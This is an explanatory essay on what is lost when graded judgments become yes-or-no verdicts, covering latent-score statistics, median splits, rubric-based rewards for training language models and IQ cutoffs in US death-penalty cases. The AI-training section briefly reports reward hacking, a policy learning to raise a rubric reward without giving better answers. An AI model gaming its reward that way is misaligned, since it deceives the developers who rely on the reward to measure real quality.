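# What is lost when graded human judgments are forced into yes-or-no verdicts

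## How a graded judgment becomes a yes or a no

A graded judgment comes in degrees, such as "fairly good" or "80% sure". Schools, courts, hospitals and AI developers often binarize such judgments, which means replacing them with verdicts that take one of two values, such as pass or fail, or guilty or not guilty. For example, a medical school examiner might watch a student interview a patient and think the consultation was good but rushed. The form has boxes for pass and fail. The examiner ticks pass, and so does a colleague next door whose student was superb, so the two forms show the same mark.

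### The underlying score and the cutoff

The usual way to describe what the examiner did is to suppose a number. The underlying score, z, is the graded quantity assumed to lie behind the verdict, whether or not anyone writes it down. The cutoff, c, is the point on the scale that divides yes from no:

verdict = yes if z > c, and no if z ≤ c

If the cutoff is 60, students who score 62 and 95 both pass, and a student who scores 59 fails. *A family of divergence-based correlation measures for contingency tables under bivariate normality* (2026) traces this use of cutoffs to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1900, and gives ability, attitude and severity as typical quantities behind the categories. The same model with several cutoffs produces ordered grades, such as fail, pass and honours.

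Examiners are not perfectly consistent, so a more realistic version adds error to the score before comparing it with the cutoff. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the chance of a yes is Φ((z − c)/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. If s is 5, the student at 62 passes about 66% of the time and a student at 70 about 98% of the time.

Nobody observes z, and statisticians disagreed early on about whether it exists. In Pearson's table of smallpox patients from an 1893 epidemic, 42 of the 1,604 vaccinated patients died, as did 94 of the 477 unvaccinated. Pearson treated recovery and death as the two sides of a cutoff on the severity of the attack, and vaccinated and unvaccinated as the two sides of a cutoff on a scale of immunity. George Udny Yule, a former student of Pearson's, answered that people who have died of smallpox are "all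 equally dead". Yule's *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912) begins with peas that have yellow or green seeds, where it is hard to see what the hidden scale would be.

Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, gets a correlation of 0.3 from the smallpox table by taking the categories as they stand, and 0.6 by assuming Pearson's hidden scores. Ekström also proves that either figure can be converted into the other once the share of people in each category is known, and concludes that the choice has little effect on what a researcher would infer about the association. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Yule's question of whether there was an underlying severity to divide into categories, because the table fits both accounts equally well.

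If one also drops the bell curves and assumes nothing about how the hidden scores are distributed, any table of categories is compatible with any correlation between the scores short of a perfect one, as Moss and Grønneberg (2023) prove in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*. Knowing each score's distribution separately helps somewhat, but in an example with ten categories per variable, the range of possible correlations was still too wide to be informative. The missing information has to come from an assumption about how the two scores vary together.

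A more basic worry is that the attribute behind the verdict may not be a quantity. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, recounts the psychologist Joel Michell's charge that test theorists never established that attributes such as anxiety have the structure that numbers require. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* repeats a milder doubt from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues about whether an underlying variable is a real entity or "a useful fiction".

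These objections apply more to z than to the graded judgment. The examiner did think "good but rushed" and could have written it down, so we can ask what the pass mark leaves out without deciding whether the student has a true consultation score of 62. The model is useful for calculating how much is lost, but any such calculation depends on the model's assumptions.

A graded judgment can reflect an attribute that comes in degrees, such as skill or blood pressure, or it can reflect varying confidence about a yes-or-no fact. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* uses HIV as its example of an attribute that medicine usually treats as truly two-valued. It contrasts this with test items, where a correct answer is commonly taken to mean that the person has passed some point on a continuous trait. A doctor can still be 80% sure that a patient has HIV, but the 80% describes the strength of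 the evidence rather than a degree of infection.

### In the question, in the record or in the action

An institution can turn a graded judgment into a yes or a no when it asks the question, when it records the answer, or when it acts on the answer. People tend to treat these as one step, and much of the argument for yes-or-no forms is based on the need to act.

When a question has only two answers, nobody states the graded judgment. The BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* argues that such questions are the wrong way to study most acquired diseases in a population. Cholera, for example, once meant an attack of profuse and often fatal diarrhoea, but doctors now know that an infection may be mild or have no symptoms. The textbook recommends replacing "Has the person got it?" with "How much of it has he or she got?"

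A two-way question may also bias the graded judgment that follows it. In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) showed people an array of tilted lines and asked whether its overall tilt was clockwise or counter-clockwise of a reference direction. The participants then set a line to the tilt they had seen. Their settings shifted away from the reference direction, toward the side they had just chosen, and the shift was larger when the array was noisier or its tilt was closer to the reference. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants the correct side in advance, asked for no decision about tilt, and found much the same shift. Luu and Stocker suggest that people treat their own verdict as fact and then consider only tilts on that side when making their estimate.

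The study tested only a handful of people looking at lines on a screen, so the size of the effect may not hold for examiners or jurors. The title of a follow-up, *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory*, suggests that the bias lies outside the remembered impression, so the original information may remain in memory after the question. Still, if a form asks for pass or fail before a mark out of ten, the examiner may not give the mark they would have given without the first question.

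Conversion can also happen in the record, when somebody has the graded value but leaves it out. For example, United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) transcripts show only "Pass" or "Fail" for the first part, Step 1, if it was taken on or after January 26, 2022. USMLE still computes an overall score and shows candidates who fail how far they were from the minimum. Earlier Step 1 results keep their three-digit scores, and USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* lists Step 2 Clinical Knowledge and Step 3 as still reporting a number beside the verdict. A hospital choosing between two applicants who passed Step 1 after the change therefore can't see their scores on the transcripts, even though USMLE has computed them.

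Acting on a judgment often requires a yes or a no. A surgeon either operates or doesn't, and a licensing board either lets someone practise medicine or doesn't. Other actions, such as setting doses, fines and prison terms, allow for degrees. But even a yes-or-no action needs a cutoff only at the moment of acting. The surgeon can record how severe the disease is before deciding whether to operate, and a second surgeon with a frailer patient can read the same note and decide otherwise. The need to act therefore does not by itself justify asking a yes-or-no question or recording only a yes or a no.

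### Degree, trade-off and context

What can go missing along the way falls under three headings.

Degree is how far a case lies from the line, which is z − c in the model. The rushed consultation and the superb one both passed, but the forms do not show that the rushed one passed only narrowly.

The trade-off between two qualities is how much of one makes up for a shortage of the other. An examiner might think that a student's warmth with a frightened patient more than made up for two forgotten questions, but a form with separate boxes for "showed warmth" and "asked all the questions" has nowhere to record that judgment.

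Context is whatever makes the same act right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, interrupting a patient is poor practice in a routine appointment but may be right when the patient has just mentioned crushing chest pain.

Losses happen at different steps. An examiner who gives one overall verdict can weigh warmth against thoroughness and allow for the chest pain before ticking the box, but the file records only the result. If the examiner must judge each item separately and someone else adds up the ticks, there may be no weighing at all, or only the fixed weights that a committee chose before the student met the patient. Adding boxes therefore preserves more detail about what the student did, but can leave out more of how the examiner interpreted it.

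### Tests, courts and clinics

Test theorists have worked with these conversions the longest. Nearly every multiple-choice test marks each question right or wrong and adds the marks into a graded total. Many examinations then convert that total into a pass or a fail. *The Academic Backbone*, a study that follows British medical students from school to specialist registration, treats such results as groupings of a continuous variable and warns that correlations calculated from the grouped results are lower than the true ones.

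Courts mostly apply cutoffs to degrees of confidence. A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court may find against a party. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Whether the defendant fired the gun is a yes-or-no fact, so the cutoff applies to the strength of the evidence for it. Legal rules also set cutoffs on quantities that themselves vary, such as a car's speed. A speed limit sets a fixed cutoff, whereas a duty to drive with reasonable care would leave the judge to weigh the road and weather.

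Clinical examinations often use both yes-or-no and graded judgments. Students move through a series of timed stations, and at each one an observer may fill in a checklist of criteria marked yes or no, such as "washed hands" or "asked about allergies". The observer may also give a global rating, a single graded score for the whole performance. Because both describe the same performance, comparing them can show what the checklist misses.

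### Training AI models on comparisons and rubrics

The fourth setting needs more explanation. A language model can continue a given text, the prompt, in many ways, some more probable than others. When developers train the model further, they call it the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

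A program can check a sum or a piece of code and return 1 or 0, but no such check exists for medical advice or essays. The older solution is to show people two answers and ask which is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these choices, then use its scores to train the policy, the model that writes the answers. Each choice is already a verdict, because the person says which answer is better but not by how much.

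A more recent solution is the rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one task. Another language model, the judge model, reads the answer and marks each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic when each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement, so that the judge never marks how fully an answer meets it. The paper gives as a large example HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues.

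The arithmetic is simple. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and v is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Checking a sum against the known answer is the special case with one criterion. In the experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. One variant used this formula with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. The table applies those weights to an invented rubric for a question about sudden chest pain.

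| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains the possible causes | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids suggesting a harmful drug | 0.8 | met | met |
| Reward | | 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64 | 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64 |

Most doctors would think answer A far better, but the formula gives both answers the same reward, so training does not favor either. Raising the first weight would break this tie but might create one between another pair of answers. A fixed weight also gives plain language the same credit when the ambulance is missing, even though plain language hardly matters then. The table also doesn't show whether B's explanation was excellent or barely adequate.

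Unlike the surgeon, the training procedure doesn't need a yes or a no, because the reward is a number and the adjustment to the policy can be large or small. The judgments become binary earlier, because the designers choose to ask the judge model for a yes or a no. Gunjal and colleagues note that their formula also accepts graded values of v, and in another of their variants the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes graded scores computed from the probabilities the judge model assigns to its possible replies, and reports that reducing each judgment to met or not met produces many ties. Whether or not the reward is graded, it is still a stand-in for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "proxy objective", and a policy can learn to raise it without giving better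 answers.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also uses Pearson's model. It treats each criterion as a test question with its own difficulty and assumes a hidden quality behind each answer. The policy's reward is the value of that quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. This can separate answers that met the same number of criteria, but how many it separates depends on the curve that links quality to the chance of meeting a criterion. With every criterion set to be equally discriminating, the bell-curve version separated 83.3% of such pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts. A logistic curve, which has almost the same shape, left every pair tied. Which of two answers earns more can therefore depend on an assumption about a score that nobody observes, much as the smallpox table gave 0.3 or 0.6 depending on what was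 assumed.

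## How much information a single cutoff discards

If an underlying score follows a bell curve, we can calculate how much of it survives a single cutoff. Take a score z with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and put the cutoff at the mean, so that half of the people get a yes. Write the verdict as D, with D = 1 for yes and D = −1 for no. D then also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two such quantities is just the average of their product. D always has the same sign as z, so the product is the distance of z from the mean. Under a bell curve, that distance averages about 0.8:

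correlation of z and D = average of |z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798

Usually the interest lies in something else that the score might predict, such as later performance at work. Call it Y, and suppose that Y = r·z + e, where r is the correlation between z and Y, and e is everything about Y that has nothing to do with z. The verdict depends only on z, so it has nothing to do with e either:

correlation of D and Y = 0.798 × r

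share of the variance in Y that D explains = (2/π) × r² ≈ 0.637 × r²

The squared correlation between the score and Y, r², is the share of the variance in Y that the score explains. Cutting the score at its mean to get a yes-or-no verdict loses about 36% of that explained variance, whatever the value of r. *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996) gives the proof.

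The same figure measures how well a verdict predicts the score itself. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the marks in the top half still have a standard deviation of about 6.

### A study of 100 people

The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, expressed this loss in terms of wasted participants. The abstract has .647, but the formula gives .637. This looks like a misprint, since the body of the paper has .637, the square of .798.

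Cohen measured the loss in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real relation. With 80 people and a true correlation of 0.3, a study that keeps the full scores has 78% power. Splitting one of the two scores at the mean reduces this to 57%, the same power that full scores would give with 50 people. The split is therefore equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80 people, or 38%. To reach 80% power, a researcher would need 133 people with the split, compared with 84 with the full scores.

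MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues put the loss at 36% in a similar example in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002), and Altman and Royston put it at a third in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006).

Some researchers split both scores, which reduces the data to a table with four cells. If both splits are at the mean, a correlation of r becomes (2/π) × arcsin r, with the arcsine in radians. Cohen had assumed that the second split would multiply the correlation by 0.798 again, and estimated a loss equal to 60% of the cases. Vargha and colleagues pointed out that this can't be exactly right, because if two scores correlate perfectly, the same people are above the mean on both, so the two verdicts must also correlate perfectly. At a correlation of 0.3, the correct formula gives 0.194 and Cohen's method gives 0.191, so the estimate of 60% hardly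 changes.

The table applies these formulas to a study of 100 people with a true correlation of 0.3. The equivalent sample is the number of people researchers would need to get the same power if they kept the full scores.

| What the researchers do | Correlation | Variance explained | Equivalent sample | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both scores | 0.300 | 9.0% | 100 | 86% |
| Split one score at the mean | 0.239 | 5.7% | 63 | 67% |
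| Split one score 1 standard deviation from the mean | 0.199 | 3.9% | 44 | 51% |
| Split both scores at the mean | 0.194 | 3.8% | 42 | 49% |

These are expected values, and a particular sample can differ from them. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of this size with this correlation, splitting one score at the median made the correlation larger in 1,620 of them by chance. A researcher who gets a stronger result after a split may conclude that the split was a good idea, when the increase was probably luck.

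The calculation also assumes that the data follow a bell curve. Cohen thought that in real data the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher, which would make the loss smaller but still considerable.

### Where the cutoff falls, and how many there are

For a cutoff at any point c, the multiplier 0.798 becomes

h / √(p(1 − p))

where h is the height of the bell curve at c and p is the share of people above it. Half a standard deviation from the mean, the verdict keeps 58% of the explained variance. At 1 standard deviation it keeps 44%, and at 1.5 only 27%.

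With a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, 93 of every 100 candidates pass. A fail places a candidate in the bottom 7 percent, but a pass could mean any score from just above the cutoff to the top of the scale. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), a study of methods for mapping disease, also identifies the distance between the cutoff and the mean as a key factor in the loss of accuracy and precision.

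Real cutoffs are often far from the mean. Most people don't have any given illness, and on many professional exams most candidates pass. Cohen describes psychiatric researchers who counted a symptom as present only at the most extreme point of its rating scale, hoping to pick out the clear-cut cases. This may well give a purer group of cases, but it discards more of the differences between everyone else than a cutoff nearer the mean would.

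Adding cutoffs quickly reduces the loss. The amount kept is the share of the original variance that remains when each person's score is replaced with their group's average. If a test divides people into equal thirds, the top third averages 1.09, the middle third 0 and the bottom third −1.09. These three values have a variance of two thirds of 1.09², or 0.79. The same calculation gives the other figures for equal groups below, and the last column shows the most that any placement of the cutoffs can keep.

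| Number of categories | Variance kept, equal groups | Variance kept, best cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 81% |
| 4 | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 90% | 92% |

Adding a third category recovers more of the lost information than adding a fourth and fifth combined. Altman and Royston say, without giving figures, that the loss with four or five groups "can be quite small", and the calculation supports this. But the sizes of the groups also matter. If an exam fails 5% of students, passes 90% and gives honours to 5%, its three grades keep only 43% of the variance, less than a single pass mark that divides the class in half would keep. These figures assume that the person or judge model doing the grading can tell the extra grades apart, which the calculation can't establish.

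### Curves, confounders and false effects

In the examples so far, a split has only made real relations look weaker, but it can also distort a relation or create one that isn't there. This is partly why MacCallum and colleagues reject some researchers' argument that an effect must be robust if it still shows up after a split.

Suppose students do best in an exam when they are moderately nervous, and worse when they are very calm or terrified. If a researcher divides them into a calm half and a nervous half, both halves may have the same average mark, and nervousness will seem not to matter. A straight line fitted to the full nervousness scores would miss the pattern too. But the researcher could plot those scores against the marks, see the curve and fit it, which is impossible with only two averages.

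Confounding is harder to notice. A confounder is a third factor that affects the outcome and is also associated with the supposed cause. Suppose researchers want to know whether coffee causes heart disease, and coffee drinkers tend to smoke. To account for this, the researchers record whether each person smokes, yes or no, and compare smokers only with other smokers. If the smokers who drink the most coffee also smoke the most cigarettes, they will have more heart disease than the other smokers, and the researchers will wrongly attribute the difference to coffee. Altman and Royston warn that when researchers adjust for a confounder that has been split into two groups, a substantial part of the confounding may remain.

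MacCallum and colleagues simulated data for 100 people. The outcome correlated 0.70 with one predictor and 0.35 with another, and the two predictors correlated 0.50 with each other. The second predictor adds no information beyond the first, because its correlation with the outcome is exactly what its correlation with the first predictor would produce (0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35). An analysis of the full scores estimated its effect as zero. Splitting both predictors at their medians made that effect statistically significant (p = 0.02).

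The psychologist Gary McClelland worked out the general pattern in a letter that Andrew Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me*. When two bell-curve predictors correlate 0.5 and a researcher splits both at the median, the correlation between them falls to 0.33, so the analysis no longer fully accounts for their overlap. Each estimated effect then mixes the predictor's own true effect with the other's in a ratio of five to one. A predictor with no effect will therefore appear to have one a fifth as large as the other's. Collecting more data only makes this false effect more statistically significant.

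Researchers also create false effects when they try several cutoffs and report the one that gives the most impressive result. Altman and Royston say researchers should never do this, because it exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Splitting a rough measure into high and low makes it less reliable. This weakens another common defence of cutoffs, that a rough measure can't support fine distinctions but can at least separate high from low. MacCallum and colleagues tested this using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. When they split a measure with a reliability of 0.80 at the median, its reliability fell to about 0.51 when they compared the verdicts with people's true scores, and to 0.50 when they asked only whether the verdicts put people on the correct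 side of the line. A third definition of reliability, more favourable to the split, gave 0.60. The original measurement errors remain after the split, and some of them now put people on the wrong side of the line.

These warnings don't seem to have had much effect on practice. In three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000, MacCallum and colleagues found at least one such split in 110 of 958 articles. Only 22 of the 110 gave any reason for it.

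### Scales and diagnoses of mental disorder

The figures above come from formulas and simulated people. The largest comparison here that uses real measurements is *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011). Its two meta-analyses, covering 58 studies and 59,575 participants, compared measures that place people on a scale of mental disorder with measures that sort them into categories. Overall, the results imply that moving from categories to a scale increases reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. Validity means how well a measure relates to the other things it ought to relate to. Markon and colleagues found the advantage in all types of samples and all forms of disorder, with little sign of exceptions, and estimated that the gain in validity would almost halve the number of participants a typical study needs.

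The 37% gain is more than the formula predicts for a split at the mean, where using the full score would raise a correlation by 25% (1 / 0.798 = 1.25). It is about what the formula gives for a cutoff 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, with roughly a quarter of people on the "disorder" side. That would fit with diagnoses applying to a minority, but it may be a coincidence, since many diagnoses combine several cutoffs and the studies measured disorders in different ways.

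A smaller study shows how agreement between repeated ratings falls as cutoffs are added one at a time. Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022), in *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced*, describe parents who rated nine symptoms of depression in 288 children from 0 to 3, and rated them again one to two weeks later. The two totals agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 0.74 when the researchers counted ratings of 2 or 3 as "symptom present" and lower ratings as absent, and to 0.44 when they then applied the official rules for diagnosing major depression. Only 34.6% of the children who qualified for the diagnosis the first time qualified again the second time.

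The 0.44 uses a different statistic from the other two, and Lahey and colleagues say it isn't directly comparable with them. The researchers also openly advocate abandoning diagnostic categories. Still, all three results come from the same parents' ratings of the same children, so the fall from 0.83 to 0.74 must come from the scoring.

### The defence of the median split

Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defend the median split in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties*, published in a consumer psychology journal. They argue that many readers find it easier to compare two groups than to interpret a slope, and that many theories are about types of people, such as introverts and extraverts. They accept that a split weakens effects but say that researchers can make up for this with larger samples. They consider false effects the serious danger and set out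 to show when these arise.

Iacobucci and colleagues' first simulation covered 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples for each. They split one of two predictors. When the predictors were uncorrelated, the split didn't distort the other predictor's effect. When the correlation was 0.5, the average estimate for the other predictor rose from 0.199 to 0.242, an increase they call very small. A second simulation modeled an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two conditions. Splitting a measured trait produced no false effect of the condition. They concluded that in such cases a median split is as good as the full score.

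They seem to be right about the experiment. A coin toss can't correlate with personality except by chance, so there is no overlap for splitting to distort. The small rise in the other simulation is less reassuring, because it is an average that includes cases where the split predictor was unrelated to the outcome and so couldn't create a false effect for the other predictor. With the correlations from MacCallum and colleagues' example, splitting only the first predictor gives the second a false effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 when both are split. Vargha and colleagues had already warned that splitting one predictor can be worse than splitting both.

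The split is also worse than the full score for measuring the effect of the trait itself. In Iacobucci and colleagues' own simulation, the average estimate for the split predictor fell from 0.300 to 0.240 even when the predictors were uncorrelated, as Cohen's multiplier predicts.

McClelland, Lynch and colleagues replied in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputing the conceptual arguments and reporting technical errors in the simulations. Iacobucci and colleagues answered in *The median split* (2015) that median splits remain "perfectly acceptable" when the predictors are uncorrelated. By then the two sides were partly addressing different questions, with one asking whether a split creates false effects and the other whether there is any good reason to accept the loss of information.

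McClelland's letter to Gelman seems to give the best answer to the argument that splitting people into two groups makes results clearer. A researcher can analyse the full scores, which uses all of the data, and then describe the result as a simple difference between two groups. In the study of 100 people, the average person in the top half scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average person in the bottom half. With a slope of 0.3, the researcher can report that the top half should do better on the outcome by about 0.48 standard deviations.

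Gelman (2015), in *Beyond the median split*, suggested as a compromise that researchers who must have groups make three and compare the top with the bottom. McClelland agreed that this beats a median split for a single predictor but objected to using it on two at once. If the predictors correlate 0.5 and the researcher keeps only people at an extreme on both, the correlation between the groupings rises to 0.7, which introduces a new error into the estimates. Gelman replied that he too prefers to analyse the full scores and sees grouping as a convenience.

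Erik van Zwet's *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) summarises his study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials, 66% of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the trials with numerical outcomes, but their estimates were still less precise and fewer of them reached statistical significance. The three statisticians conclude that researchers do compensate for yes-or-no outcomes with larger samples, but not enough. Some of these outcomes, such as death, were never numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Where the outcome did start as a number, researchers enrolled the extra patients to replace information they already had.

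### When a cutoff loses little

The loss depends on whether the differences within each group are related to what we want to know. If they aren't, a verdict can discard them without losing useful information.

A yes-or-no record may lose nothing when people really do fall into two groups. The 2020 study of disease mapping gives pregnancy as an example. MacCallum and colleagues accept a split when statistical tests for hidden groups find two, with a clear point on the scale between them. Even then, the median is usually the wrong place for the cutoff. Two psychologists argued in 1985 that people are either high or low "self-monitors", meaning that they adjust their behaviour to their company either a lot or a little, and that the two groups divide about 60 to 40. If that is correct, a median split puts at least 10 people in every 100 into the wrong group.

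Most psychological traits don't seem to divide people into distinct groups. Lahey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 183 articles that had looked for such groups, and the results consistently favoured graded differences.

Counts with many zeros are a more common exception. If a survey asks how many cigarettes people smoke per day, a large share will answer zero, so "smoker or non-smoker" is a real distinction. It still hides the difference between two cigarettes and forty, which was also the problem in the coffee study. For conditions such as migraine, where many patients may have no attacks, Van Zwet suggests that it can make sense to analyze separately how many patients had none and how many attacks the others had.

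A cutoff can also do well when the outcome has a step. Suppose Y jumps at the mean of z and is flat on either side. The verdict then captures the whole relation, and the derivation at the start of this section, applied in reverse, shows that a straight line fitted to the full score explains only 64% as much. Cohen accepted that a split can raise a correlation in cases like this, but he thought them uncommon in the behavioural sciences and recommended fitting the actual shape from the full scores. Keeping the scores lets a researcher find the step even if the cutoff was in the wrong place.

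Institutions create many such steps themselves. If a college gives a scholarship to everyone who scores above 60, students at 59 and 61 may know the same amount but have very different bank balances a year later. The verdict alone is enough to predict who has the money, but the marks would still be better for predicting who will understand next year's course.

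## How the position of the cutoff changes the conclusion

The student who misses a scholarship with a mark of 59 may know more than the one who wins it with 61, because on another day both might have scored slightly differently. Test theorists call the average a person would get over many independent sittings the true score. The standard error of measurement, or SEM, is the standard deviation of single results around that average:

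SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 15 across the whole population. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death-penalty case, gives the average standard error of measurement (SEM) of one common IQ test as 2.16 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.98.

Even a test this reliable gives unstable verdicts near a cutoff. The Court's opinion treats a score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, which corresponds to an SEM of about 2.5. With that SEM and a cutoff of 70, a bell curve gives these chances of testing above the line:

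| True IQ | Chance of testing above 70 |
|---|---|
| 65 | 2% |
| 67 | 12% |
| 68 | 21% |
| 69 | 34% |
| 70 | 50% |

IQ scores are whole numbers, and if we count only results that round to 71 or more, the 34% falls to 27%.

About 13% of people with a true IQ of 70 or below would test above 70. The opposite error would affect more people, because true IQs just above 70 are more common than those just below it. About 19% of people who test at 70 or below would have a true IQ above 70.

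A student can often retake an exam. In some American states, the line at 70 has determined whether the state could execute a prisoner.

### An IQ of 70 and the death penalty

In August 1996 Daryl Atkins and William Jones abducted and robbed Eric Nesbitt, and one of them shot him eight times. Each blamed the other, and a Virginia jury believed Jones and sentenced Atkins to death. A defence psychologist had measured Atkins's IQ at 59. At a second sentencing hearing the state's expert, who had not given Atkins an intelligence test, said his intelligence was average or better, and the jury again sentenced him to death.

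The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) held that executing people with intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The majority reasoned that such people are less culpable than the average murderer, that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them, and that they may confess to crimes they did not commit. These all vary by degree, but the ruling makes protection from execution depend on a yes-or-no judgment about whether a prisoner has intellectual disability.

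The opinion relied on clinical definitions with three parts: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, serious limits in everyday skills such as communication and self-care (adaptive functioning), and onset before the age of 18. It described the usual IQ cutoff as between 70 and 75, and left the states to decide how to apply the rule.

Raising an IQ cutoff from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people who fall at or below it. On a bell curve, 2.3% of people have an IQ of 70 or below, and 4.8% have one of 75 or below. The main professional association for intellectual disability raised its cutoff from 70 to "approximately 70 to 75" in 1992 and went back to about 70 in 2002.

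Florida set its cutoff at 70, and its courts would hear no other evidence of disability unless a prisoner had an IQ test score at or below that number. Freddie Lee Hall, sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two lowest scores for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, but because all the remaining scores were above 70, the courts would not consider that evidence.

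The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2014 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that Florida had treated an imprecise score as final and excluded evidence that clinicians would consider. If a score falls within the test's margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, including of adaptive functioning. The Court did not decide whether Hall had an intellectual disability.

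The Hall ruling left a cutoff in place but in practice raised the line for getting a hearing by about five points, because Hall's lawyers did not challenge states that stopped the inquiry at 75. With a standard error of measurement of 2.5 points, somebody with a true IQ of 70 has a 50% chance of testing above 70 but only a 2% chance of testing above 75. More people with true IQs above 70 will also get a hearing, but an unnecessary hearing is a much smaller mistake than an unconstitutional execution.

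In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority had replaced the standards of American society with those of professional associations, which keep changing their definitions. Clinicians also write those definitions for purposes other than sentencing. Alito argued that adaptive functioning may matter a great deal in deciding who needs social services but less in deciding how much punishment somebody deserves.

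The two sides disagreed about how to count states. Kennedy found 41 in which a score of 71 would not automatically make a prisoner eligible for execution, but 19 of those had abolished or suspended the death penalty. Alito counted only states that still had it and found 12 that considered the standard error of measurement, 10 that did not require it and 9 with no settled position.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a score of 74. The error range ran from 69 to 79, so the Texas court also had to consider adaptive functioning.

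### Five scores in the seventies

Neither case settled what courts should do when a prisoner has several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires prisoners to show that their IQ is more likely than not 70 or below. A federal district court called Smith's case close, considered the scores' error ranges together with his school records and everyday abilities, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed.

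The U.S. Supreme Court took *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. On 21 May 2026, it dismissed the case without answering that question. The lower courts' decision stands, so Alabama may not execute Smith.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. Alabama had never asked the lower courts to combine the scores by any particular method, and none of the experts, including the state's own, had done so. All parties accepted that the Constitution requires no single formula. Sotomayor also defended the result. The Court had required judges to consider other evidence for Hall and Moore, even though both men had several scores above 70. Clinicians don't diagnose from scores alone, and the district court had heard the experts and weighed all the evidence together.

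Alito dissented, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him in full. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined all but the part about Smith's own scores. Alito argued that courts need guidance and that psychologists have reasonable ways to combine scores, such as taking the median or calculating a composite. In his view, if a sound method puts the true IQ above 70, a court may reject the claim on that ground alone. In the part that only Thomas joined, Alito wrote that the lower courts had asked whether Smith's IQ could be 70 or below, when Smith had to prove that it was. He also wrote that Smith's trouble with buying groceries or keeping a bank account could not show that his IQ lay at the low end of the range.

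Alito imagined a defendant with twelve scores: five of 100, five in the nineties, one in the eighties and one of 71. Nobody would think this person's IQ was 70, but under the appeals court's 2023 reasoning, a judge would still have had to examine adaptive functioning. The Supreme Court had already set that decision aside in 2024, and Sotomayor replied that the appeals court had since rejected any rule based on the lowest score alone. Alito worried more broadly that without a numerical rule, a prisoner's life will depend on which expert the judge believes, even though *Atkins* had replaced case-by-case judgment with a category.

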